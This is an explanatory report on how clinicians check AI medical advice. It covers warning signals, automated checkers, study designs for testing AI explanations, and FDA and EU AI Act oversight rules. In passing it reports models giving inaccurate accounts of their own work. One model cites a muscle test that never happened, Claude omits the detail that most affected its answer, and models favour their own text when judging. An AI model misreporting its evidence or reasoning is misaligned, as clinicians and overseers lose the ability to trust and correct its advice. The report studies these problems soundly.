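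A link does not replace the third step either. The program finds the matching sentence by comparing numerical representations of meaning, and it labels a match "verified" if the similarity is at least 0.70. But "she has a fever" and "she has no fever" are similar sentences, so a note that covers the same subject as the summary can score highly without supporting it.

These timings leave out some of the work clinicians do. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, a study of official guidance on AI tools that write medical notes, lists some of it: learning how a product tends to fail, comparing its text with memory or a transcript, restoring a missing "not", and deciding whether an error matters. The guidance calls for clinicians to confirm that a note is accurate, but does not define the working conditions in which they could reasonably be expected to do so.

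Suppose that a full check takes three minutes and catches every harmful recommendation. If harmful recommendations were as common as in the Kenyan audit, clinicians would spend about 38 minutes for each one they caught, and about two hours for each one of major concern. They would spend far longer if they missed as many errors as physicians do in most experiments. GPT-4o's answers cost about half a US cent each to compute, so the clinician's time is almost certainly the larger expense.

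Doctors can shorten the check by starting with the claims that would change the treatment if they were false. In the invented case, the doctor can check the penicillin allergy later, because nitrofurantoin is not a penicillin, so the allergy does not affect the choice. The treatment does depend on whether the infection has spread beyond the bladder, which the doctor can check in a minute by taking the patient's temperature and examining her back.

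### Warnings that show where to look

Doctors could also save time if they had a warning about which answers to distrust. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a follow-up to the trial in which faulty advice from ChatGPT-4o lowered physicians' scores. This time, 72 physicians with AI training assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of these recommendations contained deliberate, serious errors.

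Half of the design was the same for all the physicians. Those in the treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, beside each recommendation, a percentage rating with a traffic light. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated their confidence in the recommendation. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green at 100%.

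Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the warnings helped only with the three faulty recommendations, they raised scores on those cases by about 15 points. This gain is more than half of the estimated loss per faulty case in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models.

The trial can't separate the effects of the traffic light and the general accuracy figure, because the treatment group saw both. Other studies suggest that the general figure contributes little. In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately* (2025), clinicians reading prostate MRI scans did not improve significantly after learning how accurate they, the AI and the two together had been.

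*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several such signals. In the study, 272 members of the public used details such as age, job and education to guess whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. They received advice from a statistical model that was right 80% of the time.

| What participants saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0 |
| Prediction only | 79.0 |
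| Prediction and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6 |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy for similar people | 81.5 |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5 |

Only the two groups in the bottom rows did significantly better than people without AI. The group that saw the accuracy for similar people also saw the overall accuracy. To calculate the accuracy for similar people, the researchers trained a second program on the first one's mistakes, used it to sort people into groups, and showed the share of correct predictions in each group. An overall accuracy of 80% is the same for every case, so people can't use it to decide which predictions to doubt.

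A signal of this kind can also mislead. The researchers chose the AI's wrong predictions so that half came with a low figure and half with a high one. Compared with the prediction alone, a low figure for similar people reduced the odds that participants followed a wrong prediction by about 45%, while a high one raised them by about 88%. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), which applies the study to physicians, describes the figure as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original results don't support this. In those cases, people who saw the figure did slightly better than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference could be due to chance. Both groups followed the errors more often than people who saw only the prediction.

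A hospital would need many audited answers to give doctors a rate of harmful answers for similar patients. If experts reviewed 50 answers about patients with chest pain and found four harmful ones, the estimated rate would be 8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 19%, which is too wide to help a doctor much. The figures would become useful only as monitoring added cases, and an update to the model could make earlier figures obsolete.

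### Can another model do the checking?

The traffic light was a simple automated checker, and one of its three raters, GPT-5.1, was in effect rating advice from its own product. This probably mattered little in the trial, because the researchers had inserted the errors and GPT-5.1 might never have produced them. In ordinary use, it would be rating its own errors, which it is more likely to accept, so the trial may overstate how often the light would warn of errors that arise naturally.

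Checking with a different model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. If a model makes 100 errors and the checker misses 10% of them at random, 10 get through. But if 40 of the 100 come from an outdated guideline that both models learned in training, the checker misses all 40, plus 6 of the other 60, so 46 get through. *ClinEdge* showed that models from different companies share weaknesses.

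The LingSante report presents a more elaborate checker, MedGuard, whose task resembles the claim-by-claim procedure. MedGuard gathers the relevant evidence, checks whether it is credible and applicable, and applies it to the case. It labels the answer safe or unsafe and gives a reason. If missing information leaves a serious doubt, the correct label is "unsafe". The largest version reached an average F1 score of 87.4% on the developers' own tests.

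That score would look less impressive in a clinic, where harmful answers are rarer than in most tests. If half of the test answers were harmful and the two kinds of mistake were equally common, the score would mean that the checker catches 87.4% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 12.6% of safe ones. At those rates, among 1,000 answers with 78 harmful ones, as in Kenya, it would catch about 68, miss 10 and raise 116 false alarms. Nearly two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong, and clinicians might learn to ignore them. Passing the check also doesn't prove that an answer is safe, and a doctor who thinks it does may look less carefully at the 10 harmful answers the checker missed.

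MedGuard was trained on the judgements of other models, so it may miss the same problems they do. The reason it gives for a label is also language-model output, so a doctor who wants to rely on that reason has to check it like any other explanation.

Fixed rules written by people are less likely to share a language model's errors. In the study with the 2-minute reviews, such rules flagged possible inconsistencies in 8 of 24 documents, including missing dates and conflicting billing codes. But they catch only the problems that somebody thought to write a rule for. In the invented case, a rule that warns whenever the record of a patient on nitrofurantoin mentions a fever would have stopped the mistake, if the nurse had entered the temperature.

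## What kind of study shows that explanations help?

Reading and checking an explanation takes a professional's time, so a hospital needs to know whether showing it improves decisions. The only direct way to find out is an experiment that compares decisions made with and without the explanation. Researchers more often ask experts to rate explanations or ask users whether they like them. These studies are cheaper, but they don't measure decisions.

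### The groups to compare

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a model's reasons help family doctors judge photographs of moles. The researchers collect photographs with biopsy results, run the model once on each, and save its answers and explanations. They then assign doctors at random to four groups:

1. No AI: the doctor sees only the photograph.
2. Answer alone: the doctor also sees "melanoma" or "harmless".
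3. Answer with explanation: the doctor also sees the model's reasons.
4. Answer with a substitute text: the doctor sees a paragraph of the same length that is irrelevant or misleading.

All three AI groups see the same saved answers, some of which are wrong. If the researchers leave out any part of this design, they leave a question unanswered.

| Missing from the study | What nobody can tell |
|---|---|
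| A group without AI | Whether the advice helps at all |
| A group with the answer alone | Whether the answer or the reasons changed the decisions |
| A group with a substitute text | Whether readers respond to the reasons or just to a confident paragraph |
| The same answers in every AI group | Whether the explanations helped or the answers were better |
| Wrong answers | Whether explanations lead readers to accept mistakes |

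Even good experiments can lack a needed comparison group. The law school test in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, which showed the clearest benefit of written reasons so far, had no group working without AI. People who saw only the AI's prediction did worse than the AI, which was right on 60% of the questions. Without a group working alone, we can't tell whether the predictions helped or confused them.

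In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, ChatGPT-4o's faulty advice lowered physicians' scores, but no group saw the AI's answer without its explanation. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the trial's cases. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies that pointed to myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The AI suggested ALS, a fatal nerve disease, and cited results from an electrical muscle test that the physicians had never received. The invented test might have persuaded some physicians and alerted others to the error. Without a group that saw only "ALS", the trial can't show which effect was larger.

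Keeping the answers the same is hard because asking a model for its reasons can change its answer. In the radiology experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, GPT-4 solved one more case when it reasoned step by step. An experiment with visual puzzles, also in the law school paper, controlled only the number of right answers. Every AI group saw six right and four wrong predictions, but those shown with written explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and those shown with heat maps came from another program. One program's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

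Researchers most often omit the substitute text, which can be either irrelevant or misleading. An irrelevant text, such as general facts about skin cancer, tests whether the content matters. If doctors accept a correct diagnosis of melanoma as often with the general facts as with the model's reasons, the reasons added nothing. A misleading text tests whether readers notice bad content. For example, researchers could attach the false claim that a round mole is lopsided to a correct diagnosis and see whether doctors hesitate. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists followed correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was wrong as when it was right, but GPT-4 may have reasoned well and badly on different kinds of cases. Adding errors to the explanations in randomly chosen cases would remove that doubt. Misleading texts belong only in vignette studies, where no patient can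 be harmed.

Some researchers show each participant everything in stages instead of using separate groups. In another puzzle experiment in the same paper, 27 people answered first without AI, then after seeing its prediction, and finally after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy was 37.0% without AI, 49.8% after the prediction and 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence at the same stages, on a five-point scale, was 3.66, 3.61 and 3.81. The explanation seems to have raised confidence but not accuracy, though it always came last, and a third look at the puzzle might have had the same effect on confidence.

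One advantage of asking in stages is that the first answer shows who changed their mind. Without it, researchers can't distinguish a doctor who followed the model from one who would have said "melanoma" anyway. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found that most used several stages. Twenty of the 22 also used novices. Experiments on novices can show how people respond to advice, but not how many errors a dermatologist would catch.

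### What to measure

A study of this kind needs at least six measures:

- **Accuracy** is the number of correct final answers divided by the number of all answers.
- **Adherence to right advice (f)** is the share of right advice that the reader's final answer matches.
- **Overriding of wrong advice (1 − w)** is the share of wrong advice that the reader's final answer does not match, where w is the share that it does match.
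- **Calibration** is, in its simplest measure, average confidence minus accuracy, so a group that is 85% sure on average and right 70% of the time is overconfident by 15 points.
- **Time** is the number of minutes per case, including any spent opening the record or a guideline.
- **Harm** is the sum of the severity of all mistakes, divided by the number of cases.

A group's average confidence can match its accuracy by luck, if the group is too sure of its wrong answers and not sure enough of its right ones. The Brier score avoids this problem. It is the average of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower scores are better. A doctor who is 80% sure scores 0.04 if right and 0.64 if wrong. Both measures require confidence as a percentage. A five-point scale, like the one in the puzzle experiment, can show that confidence rose but not whether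 it is too high, because "4" does not correspond to any particular accuracy.

Four quantities determine how accurate people are with AI advice. The AI is right in a share p of cases, and readers follow it in a share f of those, which gives p·f correct answers. It is wrong in the remaining 1 − p. Readers who follow it there are wrong too. The others, a share 1 − w, override it, but they still have to find the right answer themselves, and they succeed in a share s of attempts. Adding the two sources of correct answers gives

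team accuracy = p·f + (1 − p)·(1 − w)·s.

The formula matches the result of the law school experiment. With explanations, people accepted 89.2% of the right predictions and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, so the formula gives 0.6 × 0.892 + 0.4 × 0.475 = 72.5%, the accuracy reported. The 47.5% is the product (1 − w)·s, which combines noticing an error with being able to correct it. People may have noticed nearly all the wrong predictions and corrected half of them, or noticed only about half and corrected all of those. A hospital would respond differently in each case, because people who notice errors but can't correct them need a specialist to refer to, whereas people who don't notice need a warning. Studies should therefore report w and s separately.

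The formula assumes that each case has exactly one right answer. That is reasonable for a mole with a biopsy result, but not for many treatments, since a doctor who rejects a suitable antibiotic may choose another that works just as well. The formula also fails when the model lists five diagnoses, because there is no single answer to follow.

### An example in which explanations both help and harm

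In a hypothetical study, readers follow correct advice 88% of the time without explanations and 92% with them. Explanations also make them more likely to follow wrong advice, raising the rate from 30% to 45%. Readers who override wrong advice find the right answer half the time, with or without explanations.

| | Answer alone (%) | With explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy if the AI is right in 80% of cases | 77.4 | 79.1 |
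| Accuracy if the AI is right in 60% of cases | 66.8 | 66.2 |
| Accuracy on the cases the AI gets wrong | 35.0 | 27.5 |

The same explanations, read in the same way, improve overall accuracy with one AI system and reduce it with another. Each right answer from the AI brings a gain of 4 points and each wrong one a loss of 7.5 points, so the two balance when

0.04 × p = 0.075 × (1 − p), which gives p ≈ 0.65.

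The explanations do harm in the cases where the professional's check is supposed to protect the patient, however accurate the AI is. Readers would miss this if a study reported only the rise from 77.4% to 79.1%.

Counting mistakes also treats them as equally serious. At 80% AI accuracy, explanations would prevent 32 mistakes in 1,000 cases and cause 15 others. If the new mistakes were more than about twice as harmful as the prevented ones, the explanations would do more harm than good. This could easily happen with moles if the model's errors were mostly missed melanomas and the prevented mistakes were mostly needless biopsies. Explanations also take time to read. At 30 seconds per case, reading them would take 500 minutes, or about half an hour for each of the 17 mistakes avoided on balance.

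*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) reports preliminary results from an experiment in which some recommendations came with a predicted outcome as their explanation. With these explanations, participants seemed to follow more of the correct recommendations but override fewer of the incorrect ones. The two effects cancelled out, and accuracy was between 65.5% and 66.9% in all three groups. Comparing accuracy alone would therefore have missed both effects.

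A more recent study, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), found a more favorable but uncertain result. Written explanations raised adherence to right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. The reported confidence interval is compatible with an override rate of anywhere from about 32% to 44% with explanations. At the lower end, explanations would reduce accuracy whenever the AI was right less than about 64% of the time, assuming every override led to the right answer. The researchers warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

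The value of p also needs care, because a model's accuracy can depend on who is using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could question GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the full scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants, partly because people left out symptoms.

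Participants who used one of three language models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than participants without a model. The models often suggested a relevant condition that participants failed to report. Showing doctors saved answers is the right way to isolate the effect of an explanation, but those answers may be correct more often than the ones doctors would get in a clinic by typing their own questions.

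### How many readers, and how many mistakes?

Because a good model makes few mistakes, a study may contain too few of them to show what readers do with wrong advice. A standard approximation for the number of judgements needed in each group is

n ≈ 7.84 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (a − b)²,

where a and b are the two rates to compare. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% threshold. For the invented study with an AI that is right 80% of the time, the formula gives these numbers:

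| Outcome | Answer alone (%) | With explanation (%) | Judgements needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following wrong advice | 30 | 45 | About 160, all with wrong advice |
| Following right advice | 88 | 92 | About 880, all with right advice |
| Overall accuracy | 77.4 | 79.1 | About 9,200 |

Overall accuracy is therefore a poor main outcome for a small trial. Even if the explanations increased the acceptance of wrong advice by half, a trial designed around accuracy would probably need to be very large to detect any effect.

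These numbers treat every judgement as independent, but one trusting doctor may accept all the wrong advice and one sceptic may reject it all. Statisticians call this clustering, and correct for it by multiplying the sample by

1 + (m − 1)·ρ,

where m is the number of relevant judgements per reader and ρ is how similar one reader's judgements are, from 0 to 1. If each doctor sees 20 moles, four of them with wrong advice, and ρ is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.3. The 160 judgements become about 208, which requires 52 doctors per group and 208 for all four groups. Spitzer and colleagues had 101 radiologists in four groups.

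The puzzle experiment with different forms of support had only 20 people per group, and each person saw four wrong predictions, giving about 80 relevant judgements per group. People corrected 16.2% of the wrong predictions when they had written explanations and 37.5% when they saw the AI's probability for each option. The gap is large, but the test across all the AI groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Treating the 80 judgements per group as independent and comparing only these two groups would have given a p-value of about 0.002. This would have been misleading because the judgements were clustered and because these two groups had the largest gap of the six possible pairs.

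Responses also cluster by case. If all 52 doctors see the same four mistakes, one unusually convincing mistake can determine the result, and recruiting more doctors won't help. It is better to collect 40 mistakes and give each doctor a different set of four.

Researchers can also save money by including more wrong advice than readers would normally meet, then using the formula for team accuracy to calculate the result for a realistic p. This works only if people follow advice in the same way however often it is wrong. The caseworkers in Gosciak and colleagues' study roughly did, but doctors who use a system for months may grow suspicious of a poor one or stop checking a good one.

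A study may also aim to show that explanations do no harm. A non-significant difference is not enough for this, as the wide interval in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* illustrates. Researchers have to decide in advance how large a loss would matter, then show that the data rule it out. *No overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026) compared summaries of medical evidence written by ChatGPT-4o with the originals, using equivalence tests added after the fact. The 133 patients each read summaries on two topics, and the analysis accounted for some people giving higher scores to everything. The two versions counted as equivalent for comprehension, trust, clarity and the intention to follow the advice, but not for confidence in the decision. The texts were not self-explanations, but the same methods would suit a trial of them.

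### Expert ratings

A panel of doctors can rate a few hundred explanations in a week without running an experiment on how doctors make decisions. If the panel can check each statement against the photograph or medical record, its ratings can show whether an explanation is correct, but not whether it would help other doctors make better decisions.

Researchers usually report how well the raters agreed, but raw agreement can mislead when most ratings are favourable. Suppose two dermatologists each call 90% of the explanations good. They would agree on 82% of them by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they agree on 90%, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is

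(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44,

on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Low agreement means that the ratings depend heavily on who gave them. High agreement does not prove that the ratings are right, since the same fluent paragraph can fool both dermatologists.

Ratings are more useful when the raters don't know which model wrote the text and don't see the correct diagnosis until they have finished. Researchers should also report ratings for right and wrong answers separately, because a model that is right 90% of the time can have an excellent average rating even if every explanation of a wrong answer is dangerously convincing.

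### Satisfaction and preference

Questionnaires can measure what only users can report, such as whether they are satisfied with the explanations or find them too long. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists both of these items from earlier studies, along with one on whether the system makes clinicians more effective at managing their patients' risks. Clinicians can't know that without seeing what happened to the patients.

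Self-reported understanding has the same weakness. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, clinicians agreed on average that explanations helped them understand how a model made its predictions. Mean agreement was highest for scores that show each input's contribution (0.74), followed by counterfactual explanations (0.55) and rules (0.52). A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the answer, for example "with a smooth border, this mole would have been classified as harmless". The differences were small compared with the standard deviation of the responses, which was about 1. Clinicians who feel they understand a model may also be mistaken about it.

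Doctors and patients may want different explanations. According to *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report from November, physicians and people standing in for patients judged explanations in clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied with counterfactual ones. This finding is useful for deciding which explanations to test with each group, but it does not justify giving patients counterfactual explanations untested, because a patient can be satisfied with a false claim about how the model behaves.

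What people like and what helps them can differ. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), which studies explanations from another kind of program, treats preference and effectiveness as separate questions because people may prefer the less effective explanation. In the experiment by Behzad and colleagues on guessing incomes, people made better decisions when they saw how accurate the AI was for similar cases. But they did not report understanding the system any better, Wang notes, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the benefit.

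Explanations that people rate highly sometimes also improve their performance. In the law school experiment, the written explanations received the highest ratings for clarity, understanding and trust, and also produced the most correct answers. The ratings alone could not have shown that the answers were better. Raees and Papangelis likewise argue that measures of trust do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Surveys are still worth adding to a trial, because doctors will ignore an explanation they find tedious, even if it would help them.

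### Automatic scores

The easiest method is to compare the model's explanation with one written by an expert and count the words they share. Suppose the expert wrote "The lesion is asymmetric with an irregular border". The sentence "The lesion is symmetric with a regular border" contains five of the expert's eight words but contradicts both findings. The paraphrase "One half does not match the other and the edge is ragged" is correct but contains only two. Programs that compare meaning instead of words handle the paraphrase better, but they can still give a high score to a statement that contradicts the expert's.

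Even if the comparison were perfect, its result would depend on which expert wrote the reference explanation. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that people explain the same decision in different ways, so comparison with a single reference counts other valid explanations as errors. One dermatologist may mention a lesion's border and another its change in colour, and both may be right.

Many researchers now judge explanations with a language model, which can read thousands of them and recognise when two differently worded sentences agree. But Herrewijnen and colleagues cite Panickssery and colleagues (2024), who found that models recognise and favour their own text, and Palta and colleagues (2026), who found that written rationales sway both models and people. This makes models badly suited to finding errors in persuasive explanations. Before relying on a model, researchers should compare its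 judgements with those of experts who have seen the underlying evidence, especially on explanations of wrong answers.

Simulated readers can't replace real ones either. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with language models playing the participants. The simulated participants did better than the real ones, their results didn't vary as a human population's would, and they only weakly predicted which scenarios and models would give people trouble. The models' scores on medical exam questions were also largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. A simulation can reveal a confusing screen or a broken prompt before a trial begins, but it can't measure how often tired doctors will accept a bad explanation.

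### From vignettes to patients

A vignette study can show that explanations change decisions, but its participants know they are being watched and that their decisions won't hurt anyone. They usually don't have other patients waiting, and they often can't open the rest of the patient's record. A hospital therefore also needs evidence from real care.

In real care, a study should mainly compare the answer alone with the answer and its explanation, ideally adding a third group that works as usual with its ordinary tools, as Bean and colleagues' comparison group did. Researchers can't plant errors or misleading texts in real care, so they have to wait for the model's own mistakes. If harmful recommendations were as common as in the Kenyan audit (7.8%), each group would need about 2,050 consultations to collect 160 of them, before any correction for clustering. Experts would also have to identify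 those recommendations without knowing which group each consultation belonged to.

The trial should usually randomise doctors or whole clinics. If it randomised patients, as the trial of the PreA chatbot did, doctors might carry habits from one group to the other. Randomising clinics avoids this but increases clustering, so the trial needs more consultations. The outcomes should include delayed diagnoses, unnecessary treatment and the time doctors spent, since a note in the record shows only what the doctor decided.

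A sensible order would be to run the model silently on past cases to learn p, then use a vignette study with planted errors to estimate f, w and s, and then let a few supervised clinicians use it before a larger trial. If w rose sharply in the vignette study, the hospital could drop or rewrite the explanations without exposing any patient to them. The researchers should also keep the same model version throughout, or at least record when it changes.

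Three guidelines set out what researchers should report at different stages of research. TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. Its checklist includes the model version, the prompts and how human assessors judged the output. DECIDE-AI (2022) covers small, early studies of decision support in live clinical use. Its checklist includes how far users agreed with the system and why they departed from its advice. CONSORT-AI (2020) adds items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, including how the AI's output contributed to decisions and any analysis of the system's errors.

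These guidelines make gaps in a study easier to see, but they govern reporting, so a trial can follow them and still lack a group that sees only the answer. A report on a trial of explanations should include the exact text that readers saw and the values of p, f, w and s for each group. A hospital whose model differs in accuracy from the trial's could then put its own p into the formula to estimate whether the explanations would help there.

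## What do the law and professional duty require of the person who checks?

A hospital that uses a model needs to know who is responsible for the model's mistakes. In the United States, whether the government regulates the software depends partly on whether clinicians can check its recommendations. The European Union requires the makers and users of certain systems to arrange human oversight. Medical boards expect doctors to take responsibility for their decisions, whatever software they used.

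### The American exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support, in what is now section 520(o)(1)(E) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The exemption covers software whose maker intends it:

1. not to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph;
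2. to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline;
3. to support or provide recommendations to a health care professional;
4. to let that professional independently review the basis for the recommendations, so as not to rely primarily on them.

Software that fails any of the four conditions remains a device, and its maker may need FDA clearance or approval to sell it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third condition.

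FDA's current guidance on the exemption is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January. It replaced a version that FDA had issued on 6 January without seeking public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of public comment unusual for changes of this size. The guidance is not binding, and a maker can satisfy the statute in other ways.

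The first condition excludes from the exemption any model that analyses a photograph of a mole, however well the model explains its answer. FDA counts dermatology photographs as medical images, along with pictures taken for other reasons if software analyses them for a medical purpose. Software that examines an image and lists possible diagnoses in order of priority is one of FDA's examples of a device, although a similar list drawn from written records could be exempt.

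The exclusion comes from the statute, and FDA adds little reason for it beyond having regulated such products for many years. The rule depends on what goes into the software, not on how hard the answer is to check. If a dermatologist types "asymmetric mole, irregular border", software that works from those words may be exempt, but software that works from a photograph of the mole is not, even though the dermatologist can compare either answer with the mole itself.

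FDA interprets the third condition to exclude software that gives a single specific directive. However, it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In one of its examples, software recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. FDA would probably treat the model that recommended nitrofurantoin in the invented case the same way, as long as the doctor could review the basis for its advice.

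### Does a self-explanation count as the basis?

FDA recommends that makers meet the fourth condition by stating the software's purpose and required inputs and describing in plain language how they developed and tested it. The description should cover the data and the results of clinical studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and flag missing or unexpected data. FDA adds that clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to the patient.

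A self-explanation could supply only the part of the basis for a recommendation that concerns the individual patient. A doctor who reads a paragraph about a woman's urinary infection can't learn from it whether anyone tested the model on women like her.

Whether a self-explanation can be part of the basis for a recommendation depends on what "basis" means. It could mean the evidence that supports the recommendation, such as the laboratory report and the guideline. A self-explanation that points to both would then help, even if something else led the model to its recommendation, because the doctor can weigh the evidence independently. FDA's examples of software that meets the fourth condition mostly fit this reading. One program lists treatments for kidney failure, identifies the practice guidelines it used, and shows how the patient's details match the guidelines' criteria.

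But "basis" could also mean what produced the recommendation. Another of FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. FDA classifies it as a device partly because clinicians cannot find out "the key variables that influenced the recommendations". A language model could write a list of key variables, but the list might be wrong. In the test by Matton and colleagues, Claude never mentioned the detail that affected its answers most.

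FDA has not settled the question. It mentions AI only in passing, as one of several methods that software might use, and does not discuss the reasons a model gives for its own answer. The statute's stated aim slightly favours the first reading, since a doctor who can rebuild the argument from the record and the guideline does not rely primarily on the model. That works for a choice of antibiotic, but less well when the evidence leaves the answer open, because the doctor then has to rely on the model's judgement and needs to know what influenced it. A careful maker would supply both links to the sources and the results of tests that changed the inputs.

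FDA also excludes software for urgent decisions, because it considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for the software's recommendations. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth without clarifying when a decision is "time-critical". FDA's examples concern the urgency of the patient's condition, not the clinician's workload. The specialists who spent 15 seconds on each PreA report were seeing patients by referral, so few of their decisions would count as time-critical, even though they had little time for review.

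In its examples of exempt software, FDA assumes that the clinician will have enough time and training. The statute concerns the maker's intent, so makers generally do not have to prove that clinicians catch errors, though FDA says that some may need to test usability.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers, and from when

The main duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can fall into this class in two ways, which the law firm Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act Commission publishes draft guidelines on identifying high-risk AI systems* describes as independent. It may be, or be part of, a regulated product, such as a medical device, that needs an assessment by an outside body. Or it may have a use listed in Annex III, such as deciding who gets into a school or who receives public benefits.

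The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties on information and oversight in Articles 13, 14 and 26. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The classifications in the table follow the Act and the European Commission's examples in *Education and vocational training* and *Essential Services*.

| System | Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply from | Article 86 right to an explanation |
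|---|---|---|
| Medical device that reads moles or X-rays and needs outside assessment | 2 August 2028 | No |
| Emergency department system that prioritises patients without diagnosing them | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| System that assesses who is entitled to health care or benefits | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
| Grading that counts towards a final mark, or selection for admission | 2 December 2027 | Yes |
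| Language app that students choose to use for practice | Not covered | No |

Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. For medical devices, the Commission may also limit particular requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

It is uncertain which AI systems in education count as high-risk. Annex III, as reproduced in Media and Learning's *AI in Education* (2026), covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process". The examples in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are narrower. They exclude a pronunciation tool that gives students feedback, because teachers do not use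 it for grades. It is therefore hard to classify a maths tutor that a school assigns to its pupils, like LearnLM. The guidelines offer the Commission's interpretation, but the final interpretation is up to the courts.

Some of the exemptions rely on the professional's check, much as the American one does. The Commission treats a chatbot that answers a case handler's legal questions about a person's claim as high-risk, even though the case handler makes the decision. It treats a program that summarises medical reports for the same case handler as exempt, partly because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. If case handlers edit summaries as lightly as the residents at NYU Langone did, the check that supports this exemption is weaker than it appears.

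### What providers and deployers must do

The Act divides duties between the provider, usually the company that develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it professionally. Hospitals, schools and doctors who run a practice are deployers. An employed doctor who checks the answers is neither, so the deployer's duties fall on the employer.

Article 13 of the EU's amended AI Act requires providers to tell deployers how accurate the system is and what could reduce its accuracy. They must also supply information that helps to explain or interpret its output, but only "where applicable". The article does not require systems to write reasons for their answers, and it sets no standard of faithfulness for any reasons they do write.

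Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) treats the awareness requirement as an attempt to remove bias from human oversight by law.

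Awareness is a weak safeguard, since the physicians in the first trial by Qazi and colleagues had 20 hours of AI training and still did much worse with faulty advice. In the follow-up trial, warnings beside each recommendation seemed to help. Article 14 allows providers to build protective measures into the system, so a provider could include such warnings there instead of a paragraph in the manual.

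Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. They must tell people when an Annex III system helps to make decisions about them. The article doesn't explicitly require that overseers be given enough time, although "support" could reasonably include it.

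Providers and deployers of all AI systems, whether high-risk or not, already have a duty concerning their staff's knowledge of AI. They originally had to ensure that staff knew enough, but since the 2026 amendment they only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

### What the affected person can demand

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on an Annex III system seriously affects them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A teacher could meet much of this duty by giving their own reasons for a grade, but simply passing on the model's reasons may give the student an inaccurate account of why the system proposed that grade.

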